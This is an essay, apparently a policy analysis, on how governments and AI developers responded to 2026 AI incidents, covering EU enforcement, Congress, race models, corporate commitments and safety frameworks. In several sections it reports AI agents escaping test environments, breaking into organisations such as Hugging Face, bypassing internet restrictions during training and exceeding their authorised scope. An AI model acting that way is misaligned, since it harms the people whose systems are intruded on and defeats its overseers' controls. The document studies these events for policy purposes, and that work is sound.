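Trump also discussed AI with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. Axios reported in September that the two governments would hold regular talks (*U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*), and the American side also announced a channel for reporting AI incidents. The channel could help in a crisis between the two countries, but it doesn't place any obligation on developers in either country.

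### Brussels

The European Commission was better placed to act than any American agency because its enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August, after the Hugging Face intrusion and before the company heads' appeal. According to Mätzler, the AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, set up channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to help it test models.

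The August requests were general. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, the Commission approached OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins in October. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that it had sent further questions on 6 November, including how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe.

The AI Act obliges these companies to report serious incidents, and Virkkunen said they had done so. But she also said the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). In her view, the companies did not always know what their own agents were doing. If so, fines cannot ensure that every incident is reported, since a company cannot report an incident it has not noticed.

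It is also unclear whether the AI Act covers what happened, and a court may have to decide. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the case the act's first enforcement test. The agents were in testing when they escaped, and some lawyers argue that the act applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply if a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the break-ins might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

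In early December the European Commission was planning to open formal proceedings that month or in January. Its spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Although its powers were already in force, the Commission had spent more than three months gathering facts. It also risked a dispute with Washington, since Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms.

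### After the elections

The Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In one exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

Public attention had not faded after four months, but much of it concerned electricity bills and land. Voters passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to take up a bill that would change federal permits for energy projects and protect customers from some of the power costs of data centres.

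The other subject Congress acted on was chip exports to China. On 29 October the *New York Times* reported on Megaspeed, a data centre company already accused of helping to supply restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese customers. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips through data centres abroad, and a week later it put Megaspeed on its export blacklist. House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. These binding rules came quickly, but they limit who can buy or rent chips and do not require American developers to make their own models safer.

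There was less agreement on frontier safety. An Associated Press report carried by WPXI in early December found no clear consensus on what a final bill could include. Lawmakers had not decided whether federal rules should override state laws or whether the Senate needed a new AI committee. In the House, some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel because it would take work away from their own committees. More than two dozen House members formed an AI safety caucus, which has no power to compel anyone but plans to study incidents as they happen and advise Congress.

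The bills that refer to the summer's incidents stay close to the problems those incidents involved, covering shutdown switches, the tracking of agents, and the right to sue when an agent hacks someone. Fewer of them deal with biological weapons, the danger that had most worried many supporters of early regulation. No event in 2026 brought that danger to public attention in the same way.

### How long each step took

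The table shows the number of days from each warning to 4 December 2026. A "new binding rule" is a federal or EU rule that was made after the warning and covers the same danger.

| Warning | Proposal | New binding rule | Enforcement of a new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion, disclosed 16 July | 7 days, AI Kill Switch Act | None after 141 days | None |
| Anthropic's three break-ins, disclosed 30 July | 41 days, Stop Rogue AI Act, whose sponsors cited Hugging Face | None after 127 days | None |
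| Company heads' appeal, 12 September | Under 3 weeks, the superintelligence ban that its sponsors had already announced | None after 83 days | None |
| Press report on Megaspeed, 29 October | Chip bills already before Congress | 18 days, Commerce rule | 25 days, Megaspeed blacklisted |

Megaspeed was blacklisted under older export powers. Commerce officials had investigated the company for months before the press report, so the true delay was longer than 25 days.

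Authorities that already had powers acted faster than legislators trying to create new ones. The AI Office sent formal requests 39 days after Hugging Face's disclosure, and the FTC sent subpoenas after 90 days. But both were asking for information, and by early December neither had ordered a developer to change anything. The only public order that stopped a frontier model that year was the June order.

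### Were governments indifferent?

Ball's third condition was that policymakers would remain indifferent for 6 to 18 months while models became dangerous. They were not indifferent in 2026. He had written that he would be shocked if frightening new abilities did not "meaningfully change the policy conversation", and he was right. But a changed conversation does not by itself restrain developers, and after the intrusion, the strongest restraints on the most capable models were the pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic imposed on some of their own work.

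It is too early to say that governments have failed Ball's test on timing, because 18 months from Hugging Face's disclosure runs to mid-January 2028. Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 and will have to be reintroduced. If the new Congress matched California's pace on SB 53, which took 12 months from introduction until its first duties took effect, federal rules would begin at the very end of Ball's period. At New York's pace of 21 months, they would begin in the autumn of 2028. If the 18 months are counted from the jump in cyber capability in April 2026, they end in October 2027, and even California's pace would be too slow.

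Congress is unlikely to match California. A bill needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so the Democrats need four Republican votes. To override a Trump veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican House members. Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry, though a few Republicans have themselves proposed slowing it. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, told the Associated Press that she was more optimistic than a year earlier because the public had become engaged and states were passing laws.

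### Is a limited response enough for limited harm?

A defender of the governments could argue that their response fit the evidence. The agents broke into a few organisations, nobody died, and the damage was far below the $500 million that would have counted as a critical harm under SB 1047. The companies disclosed the incidents and stopped some of their work, and regulators began collecting facts. On this view, licensing a whole industry after every computer intrusion would be far too much regulation.

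This answer works for the harm already done, but a small incident can also change how likely a large one seems. In the worked example earlier, a government that raised its estimate of the danger from 5% to 20% could justify waiting only if it was more than twice as sure of being ready in time. Someone who thinks the summer's incidents justify that increase should want binding rules now, even though the incidents did little damage, while anyone who regards them as badly configured tests, which engineers can correct, may hardly change the estimate.

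A limited response is also safer when a government can quickly escalate. The European Commission can move from asking questions to issuing orders and fines without new legislation, if a court accepts that the AI Act covers the case. The US federal government would have to rely on powers that Congress granted for other purposes, as the government did in June.

### The risks of hurried rules

The June order was fast, but it also shows the risks of acting quickly. It restricted access by nationality, and Anthropic could comply only by cutting off Americans too. The government gave no specific explanation and withdrew the restrictions after 18 days. That was a short time to resolve a serious concern, but if the concern was not serious, every customer lost access to the models without good reason.

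A law passed in a hurry is harder to withdraw than an order. Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The government later used one section of it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress ended this only in June 2015, after a federal appeals court ruled that the section did not permit it.

Part of Johnson's objection was that the United States would lose its lead over China under a moratorium. He also said that companies that wanted to slow down could do so without being told. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. His suspicion is reasonable, since established firms may welcome rules that burden their smaller competitors more. But it is a reason to write the rules independently of those firms, and it applies at least as strongly to an accord that lets them set the standards.

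*A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) proposes that Congress set up a commission of lawmakers, companies and independent experts that would make its first report within six months. Zoë Baird, a former Commerce Department adviser, led the Markle Foundation when it convened a task force on intelligence after the 2001 attacks. The task force produced a plan for sharing information between agencies in six months, and agencies began to follow it well before the official 9/11 Commission had finished its work. She thinks that independent reviewers inside the companies and government safety reviews should start at once, without waiting for the new commission's report.

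Agencies following the Markle plan could reorganise much of their own work, but a frontier developer can ignore a commission's advice until Congress turns it into law. A commission that began in January 2027 would report in July. If legislation took another 12 months, the rules would take effect in the summer of 2028.

Irreplaceable, an advocacy group, proposes halting all frontier AI development while Congress writes a careful law. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, argues that a slow legislature needs the time. But unless the companies agreed to stop, Congress would first have to quickly pass a law authorizing the halt.

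## How do organisations trade future value against value they can realise now?

A company that halted frontier development would lose revenue at once, while the benefit would come years later, or never if the danger did not exist. Governments face a similar trade-off when they pay for preparation. Both give up revenue, votes or visible results now for protection that matters only if the risk arrives.

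### Impatience and costs that fall on others

Suppose a measure costs 10 today and averts a loss of 1,000 that has a 3% chance of occurring in year five. The expected benefit is 30. Organisations usually count a later benefit for less than an immediate one, so at an annual discount rate of d the measure is worth

0.03 × 1,000/(1 + d)⁵.

At a discount rate of 3%, the measure's future benefit is worth 25.9 today, more than twice the measure's cost. At 25% it is worth only 9.8, which is less than the cost, so an impatient organisation would turn the measure down.

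A patient organisation may also turn down the measure if most of the loss would fall on other people. Even at a 3% discount rate, an organisation that would bear a tenth of the loss values the measure at 2.6. The table shows both effects.

| Share of the loss it would bear | Value at 3% | Value at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| All | 25.9 | 9.8 |
| Half | 12.9 | 4.9 |
| A tenth | 2.6 | 1.0 |

Impatience and bearing only part of the damage need different remedies. A law that made the organisation pay for half of the damage would persuade a patient organisation to spend the 10, but not an impatient one. An organisation that would bear only a tenth of the damage would not spend the 10 however patient it was, because its share of the expected loss is 3 before any discounting.

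Staff turnover has much the same effect as impatience. If a manager has a 20% chance of leaving each year and cares only about what happens before leaving, a measure worth 25.9 to the company is worth 8.5 to the manager. *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal, 2005) surveyed 401 American financial executives. More than half said they would delay a new project to meet an earnings target, even if it cost the company some value.

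### Voters reward relief but not preparation

Natural disasters are a good test of elected governments because the same government pays to prepare for them and to help afterwards. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal spending, disaster damage and presidential election results across more than 3,000 American counties from 1988 to 2004. They tested whether the president's party did better in a county when the federal government had spent more there in the three years before the election. They allowed for disaster damage, the party's previous result, lasting differences between counties and national conditions in each election year.

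Increasing disaster relief spending from $1 to $10 per person raised the party's share of the county's vote by about 0.8 percentage points, or roughly $27,000 for each extra vote. Spending on preparedness, such as flood protection and contingency plans for earthquakes, had no detectable effect on the vote. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, a ratio of about 16 to 1.

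Yet preparedness saved far more money than it cost. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on it reduced damage by about $7 within one four-year election cycle and by about $15 in total, after allowing for interest and for the ageing of flood defences and similar works. The $15 is an average, and the next project would return less if the government had already paid for the most urgent ones, but the return would have to fall by more than 90% before the project lost money.

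The paper's tests suggest an explanation other than the short-sighted voters in its title. Voters gave no credit even for preparedness projects that began and ended within a single presidential term, and spending in the final year before an election had about the same effect as spending over three years. Who received the money mattered more than when it was spent. Relief won votes when the government paid it directly to individuals, but not when it went to collective purposes such as clearing debris.

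This is discouraging for AI policy, since nearly all preparation for catastrophic AI risk is collective. Nobody receives a cheque when a government hires model evaluators or screens orders for synthetic DNA. Voters also have some chance to learn which flood defences work because floods recur, whereas an AI catastrophe has no precedent. However, Healy and Malhotra could not measure media coverage, so a government might still get credit for preparation that people hear about. Administrations also sent more relief to counties that already supported them, which weakens the evidence. Controlling for the previous vote reduces this problem but may not remove it.

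### Why a developer that fears disaster may still hurry

AI developers also have reason to neglect the future because a rival may overtake them. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled several teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

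If there is no disaster, the winning team gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how much a team minds losing to a rival. In a disaster, every team gets 0, including the winner. The teams do not discount the future.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can win by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. The follower prefers this to losing if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. This is true whenever s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader loses the race if it chooses a safety level above Δ/e. With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity (e = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If e is 0.5, the chance is 60%. If e is 0.2 or less, the leader can take full precautions and still win.

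Adding teams usually narrows the lead and makes disaster more likely. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were surprised to find that knowing more about teams' capabilities can also make disaster more likely. Suppose each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and enmity is complete. Two teams that know neither capability both choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. If they know both capabilities, the chance averages 67%, because teams that find themselves close together cut their precautions the most. The model does not cover disclosure of safety practices, so this result is not an argument against requiring developers to disclose theirs.

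Real developers compete for customers year after year, and the one in second place can still earn a great deal. The model assumes a single prize, which is realistic only if AI improves itself so fast that a brief lead becomes permanent.

Governments can race as well. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues against giving up safety oversight to stay ahead of rival countries. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so a government that weakened its rules would give up lasting protection for a lead of a few months. Abiri also argues that well-designed rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty. The race model suggests why governments might weaken their rules anyway. When the lead is small, each side has more to gain by cutting precautions first, even though doing so gains the two sides nothing collectively. Abiri's argument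 would be weaker if a few months' lead in the most advanced AI were enough to secure a lasting military advantage.

### What more safety research would cost

In Gan's model, a developer starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers, and would reach the model's highest capability level in 18 months. Giving safety research more computing power cuts an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe to 51%, but customers lose 11.5% of the service they would have received in those 18 months, or about two months' worth. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25%, it falls to 14% for the same loss of service.

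The extra computing power can also come from capability research. Customers then wait longer for better models and for the computers that researchers would have released to them when the research ended. If customers could not use those computers, they lose little from the delay. In Gan's main scenario, slowing research sacrifices less value if customers will have less than 63.5% of the computing power once capability research is finished. One frontier developer's accounts for 2026 show at least 73% of its computing spending going to uses other than serving paying customers. With that much in research, slowing it sacrifices less value even if customers could use every computer it released.

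Slowing research is also what a company in a race least wants to do. Gan models a single developer under a regulator and represents the threat from rivals as a 12-month limit on delay, so the result describes what a regulator might require rather than what competing companies would choose. Safety knowledge reduces every later risk, so the developer's spending on it should be highest early on, relative to its spending on customers, but an impatient company would put that spending off.

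### What OpenAI and Anthropic gave up in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted delays in 2026 that no law required. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI reported that for two weeks in August it had paused some of the training that prepares its newest models for release, and that it had held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused training in its riskier environments for several weeks and had halted outside cyber evaluations.

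On 20 September an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI then paused other training of its most capable models and any use of those models with tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). Days later it shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

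This conduct is evidence against the bleakest reading of the race model, in which no leader can risk slowing down. But the training pauses came after the Hugging Face intrusion or a later escape, so they resemble disaster relief more than preparation. They were also short, and OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it let its largest training run go ahead.

The shelved release is better evidence of restraint, because OpenAI gave up a finished product because of what its own tests found. But it also had a commercial reason, since few businesses want an agent that exceeds its instructions. Much of the harm from an unreliable product falls on the company that sells it, whereas the company would suffer only a small part of the harm from an epidemic that one of its customers started. OpenAI's caution about unreliability is therefore weak evidence of how it would treat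 the risk of an epidemic.

Dario Amodei proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026): outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic, which had already dropped its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, committed only to the evaluators. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The race model would predict Anthropic's choice, because evaluators do little to help a rival catch up, while a company that slows down alone could lose its lead.

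Companies often defend this position by saying that if they stopped, a less careful rival would win. The race model only partly supports this argument. In the example with a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity, a leader that raises its safety level from 0.2 to 0.3 loses to a follower at just under 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises from 80% to 90%. But if the leader goes to 0.5, the follower can win at just under 0.3, and the chance of disaster falls to 70%. Restraint by one company therefore makes everyone safer if it is large enough to let the follower win without cutting its precautions very much. The leader is unlikely to volunteer, though, because it would still lose the race.

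### Anthropic's mission on the stock market

When Anthropic sold shares to the public, it had to explain its priorities to investors in a *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American law requires before such a sale. The statement, filed on 26 October, mentions the "Company Purpose" of benefiting humanity 42 times but gives no assurance that the company will achieve it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* quotes Anthropic's warning in the filing that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Anthropic also concedes that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

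In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the newsletter writer thezvi concludes from the filing that Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does. In his reading, its main business plan is to use AI to speed up its own AI research, with a warning that it would otherwise lose to its rivals.

Part of the pressure to release models quickly is financial. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak, so delaying a release soon reduces its sales. Since late 2025 the company has also committed to paying at least $417 billion for chips and servers, nearly 13 years of revenue at its early 2026 rate.

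*Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, Fortune, 2026) suggests that boards ask what a 90-day delay would cost before they approve a launch. Anthropic could probably afford one. It held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to thezvi. If it paid the $417 billion evenly over seven to ten years, 90 days of payments would come to between $10 billion and $15 billion, which its reserves could cover even if it had no revenue. The share sale then brought in more than $107 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The larger obstacles to a delay are therefore the company's rivals and its investors' expectations.

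Public shareholders cannot force Anthropic to release a model. Its seven founders hold 50.1% of the ordinary votes, and the independent Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board. But shareholders who worry about safety have little power either. Sharma points out that outside investors can enforce the trust's terms only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year. Under the company's safety policy, the chief executive and one other officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the trust must also approve the assessment if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its model adds little to the risks from other developers. According to thezvi, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This arrangement protects the company from impatient shareholders, but how long it is willing to wait for returns then depends mostly on the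 founders.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a company that must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that this could lead some investors to value the stock less. But Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above its target range of $70 to $78, and they rose 17% on the first day. Investors may have thought that a reputation for safety is good for business, or they may have expected that the public purpose would never stop a profitable release, and we can't tell which from the share price.

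### A modest rule now or a stronger one later

Organisations that campaign for AI rules make a similar trade. They can use their money, credibility and political support now to win a modest law, such as a duty to publish safety plans, or save them to seek a stronger law when the danger is clearer.

A modest law gives some protection in the meantime and gives officials information and practice. The case for holding back is that legislators may consider the subject settled once they have passed something, and that companies may accept a weak law to avoid a strict one. An organisation also loses credibility if it warns of a danger that does not appear. Leicht thought this had already happened to some safety advocates by 2024.

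Suppose a modest law would avert 10% of the expected loss and is certain to pass if an organisation uses its influence to support it now. A strong law would avert 60% and would replace the modest one if both passed. If the organisation waits, the strong law has a 30% chance of passing in time, so waiting averts 18% of the loss on average. If it gets the modest law passed first, and the strong law then has a probability p of passing in time, the average is 10 + 50p percent. Passing the modest law first is therefore better unless it cuts the strong law's chance from 30% to below 16%.

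The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether a modest law makes a stronger one less likely, and there are past examples on both sides. Governments began tightening the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer within three years. But the American drug law of 1906 lasted more than 30 years, until a poisoning scandal led to its replacement, and governments have avoided reopening the ban on blinding lasers.

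Encode, an advocacy group founded by young people, co-sponsored SB 1047 and, after the veto, settled for co-sponsoring the more modest SB 53. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, instead set out in its 2024 communications strategy to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. It is risking its credibility now on a demand that few governments are ready to meet.

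Some donors choose to wait. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, runs a Patient Philanthropy Fund, which invests donations until they can do the most good, possibly decades or centuries from now. This makes sense if the best opportunities are far off, but it suits AI rules badly if there is little time to shape them. If the opportunity to shape them has a 20% chance of closing each year and the fund earns 5% a year, a dollar grows to $1.16 after three years. But there is only a 51% chance that it can still be used to shape the rules, so its expected value for that purpose is about 59 cents.

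Credibility may fade if an organisation doesn't use it. If an organisation stays silent for years, legislators may never have heard of it when they finally want advice. It would give up less by preparing for that moment while it is already active, drafting a strong law as it campaigns for a modest one.

### Arrangements that lengthen horizons

Public benefit status lets a company's directors be patient but does little to make them so. Under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is registered, shareholders in a listed company can sue directors for failing to balance profit and purpose if they hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Members of the public cannot sue on these grounds, even though the purpose is supposed to benefit them.

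Governments can hand decisions to an agency whose leaders do not face elections. Central banks are the best-studied example. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993) that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no clear loss of growth. Independence may not have caused the lower inflation, because countries that dislike inflation may also be more willing to grant independence. People can also judge a central bank by the published inflation rate, but they have no comparable number for judging a regulator that is trying to prevent an AI catastrophe.

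An organisation can also set resources aside in advance so that nobody can divert them when money is short. Gan finds that a developer loses little by fixing the share of computing power for safety research before it knows how well such research will work, provided that the research does not also make models more capable. But the commitment has to be binding. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, over four years, to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It dissolved the team responsible for this research in May 2024. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote when he left that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power. An outside auditor could check whether a developer keeps such a commitment, but would have to tell safety research from capability research, which is often hard.

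Liability addresses the other half of the discounting example by making an organisation bear more of the loss, and the evidence for it is stronger. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), Judson Boomhower studied a Texas rule that required oil and gas producers to post a bond or other financial security, so that they could no longer avoid paying for environmental damage by going bankrupt. He found that some small producers with poor environmental records left the industry and that pollution fell sharply. Texas could set the size of the bonds because it knew from long experience what abandoned wells cost to clean up. A government that wanted a similar bond from AI developers would have to choose the amount without that experience.

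## Can rules be agreed now and take effect when a capability appears?

A government can use an if-then commitment to decide now what should happen if a danger appears, even if it cannot yet judge how large the danger is. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form, in which a developer whose model has capability X must delay release or further development until safeguards Y are in place. A working commitment therefore needs to specify the capability, a test for it, the required safeguards, and the consequence if they are missing.

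People who disagree about the danger can accept the same commitment to require strong safeguards if a dangerous capability appears. Someone who expects dangerous models next year thinks the safeguards will start soon, while someone who thinks such models will never come expects little more than regular testing. If the capability does appear, nobody has to negotiate a new law, so the government is more likely to be ready in time after a warning.

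The two sides still have to agree on the threshold, and those who think a catastrophe is close will want a lower one. Karnofsky doubts that the approach can ever be cautious enough for people who think the risks are huge and imminent. He also considers it a poor fit for harms that build up through many small incidents, which governments may handle better by responding as they occur. He helped develop the idea in 2023, and he discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

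### A threshold for help with biological weapons

Karnofsky's main example is a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. A model reaches his capability threshold if it could give a malicious person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The person he imagines has a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise.

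Once a model can do this, the developer may release it only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting such advice. The developer must also store the model where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not release or even keep the model.

Uplift studies with harmless microbes come closest to testing for this threshold, but they are slow and expensive. Researchers can also have a human expert play the part of a future model and advise novices by text message, which reveals the steps where advice helps most. They can then turn the transcripts into quick automated tests. The most common tests are simpler and consist of questions about biology or chemistry. A model that does badly on them is unlikely to be a good adviser, but a high score doesn't show that a model would be a good one.

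An early-warning test has to give the developer enough time to build the safeguards. Suppose the safeguards take nine months to build, the developer tests its models every three months, and each round of tests takes a month to run and interpret. In the worst case, a model crosses the warning line the day after a test, so the line must come at least 13 months (9 + 3 + 1) before the threshold.

Suppose also that a novice's chance of success with the best model doubles every D months. To give M months of warning before that chance reaches 10%, the developer has to set the warning line at

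10% × 2^(−M/D).

The table compares a commitment agreed in advance with a law that the legislature starts writing only after the warning. The law takes 21 months, as New York's did, and developers build the safeguards in the meantime, so the warning has to come 25 months ahead.

| Doubling time | Warning line if the response is already agreed (13 months) | Warning line if the law comes afterwards (25 months) |
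|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| 6 months | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 4 months | 1.1% | 0.1% |

At a success rate of 0.6%, about one novice in 180 would succeed, too few for any practical trial to detect. Agreeing on rules in advance therefore helps mainly by allowing the warning to come later, when there is more to measure.

The developer also needs a safety margin, because users may later draw out abilities that its tests missed. If the true chance of success could be twice the measured one, the developer should lower a 2.2% warning line to 1.1%.

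If progress is faster than expected, the developer has to hold the model back to make up for the lost time. With a warning line of 2.2% and a doubling time of four months instead of six, the capability reaches the threshold less than nine months after crossing the line, so the developer would have to hold the model back for a little over four months. If the capability passes both levels between two tests, holding the model back is the only protection left.

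Anthropic's 2023 policy required a numerical margin of this kind, a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which counts better training methods as well as more computing power. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, a sixfold buffer would last a little over nine months. Tests every three months would leave about six months to build safeguards, and tests every six months would leave about three. In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the buffer and raised the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), frequent testing had left its teams too little time to improve their methods, and the science was not mature enough for anyone to know how large a buffer should be.

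### OpenAI's thresholds in use

In December 2023, OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which rates models by their dangerous capabilities. A model rated High needs strong safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development.

Biology was the first area in which a model reached High. In June 2025, as its models approached that level, OpenAI described plans for stronger safeguards, wider testing and work with outside experts, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). In July it treated ChatGPT Agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, as its first High model in biology. The June warning came before this designation, which was the aim of the commitment.

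In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with High capability in cybersecurity, as a precaution. It then strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch. It trained models to refuse harmful requests, added automated classifiers to catch requests that got through, and investigated misuse.

Six months later, on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached Critical. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model whenever it used tools.

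OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. If the system detects a probable breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). It limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards had to catch the requests that Astra did not refuse, about one in 12. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

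The thresholds led OpenAI to delay some of its work and pay for monitoring. But the company set the levels, ran the tests and decided that its safeguards were good enough. Under the framework as Karnofsky described it in 2024, OpenAI could release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that risk was high or lower. OpenAI now asks whether the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, which is harder for an outsider to check.

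A serious incident can also happen before any model reaches the highest threshold. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, when OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest, and did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools. It has since said it will revise its framework to take more account of the settings in which models work.

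### Anthropic withdraws its pledge

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, Anthropic promised in its first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023 to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise. Anthropic argued that the total risk depends on what every frontier developer does. If one paused while others continued with weak protections, it said, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

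The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the industry. If a model could help people with basic technical training make known biological weapons, the company promises to keep protections at least as strong as its current ones. It expects these protections to meet its recommendation for the industry but does not guarantee that they will. For models that could automate the work of large research teams, it recommends security against even the strongest states, but says it cannot guarantee how safe its own systems would be.

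Two promises to delay remain, both for models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic will delay if it has such a model, lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic does not yet match them. Neither promise applies in a close race with even one careless rival, when the temptation to cut precautions is greatest.

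The policy also introduced a published safety roadmap and reports, every three to six months, on the risks of Anthropic's models. Anthropic calls the roadmap's targets public goals rather than hard commitments. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believed it had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no AI company's safety promises were worth anything.

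Karnofsky expected this difficulty in 2024, when he suggested that voluntary commitments include an escape clause letting a company abandon them if a competitor without such commitments was close to building a more capable model. He also wrote that voluntary commitments would not stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. Anthropic's explanation is a good argument for rules that bind all frontier developers, and the company itself recommends that third parties judge every developer's safety case. But the explanation gives little reason to rely on any company's promise before such rules exist.

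### Grading the companies' frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and how it organises its decisions, and these four areas count equally. On each criterion, a company could score from 0%, for not mentioning the subject, to 100%. One researcher first scored three of the areas and another scored the fourth, then two others checked all the scores for consistency.

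Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. OpenAI scored 33%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the group's best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could improve a great deal by copying their competitors.

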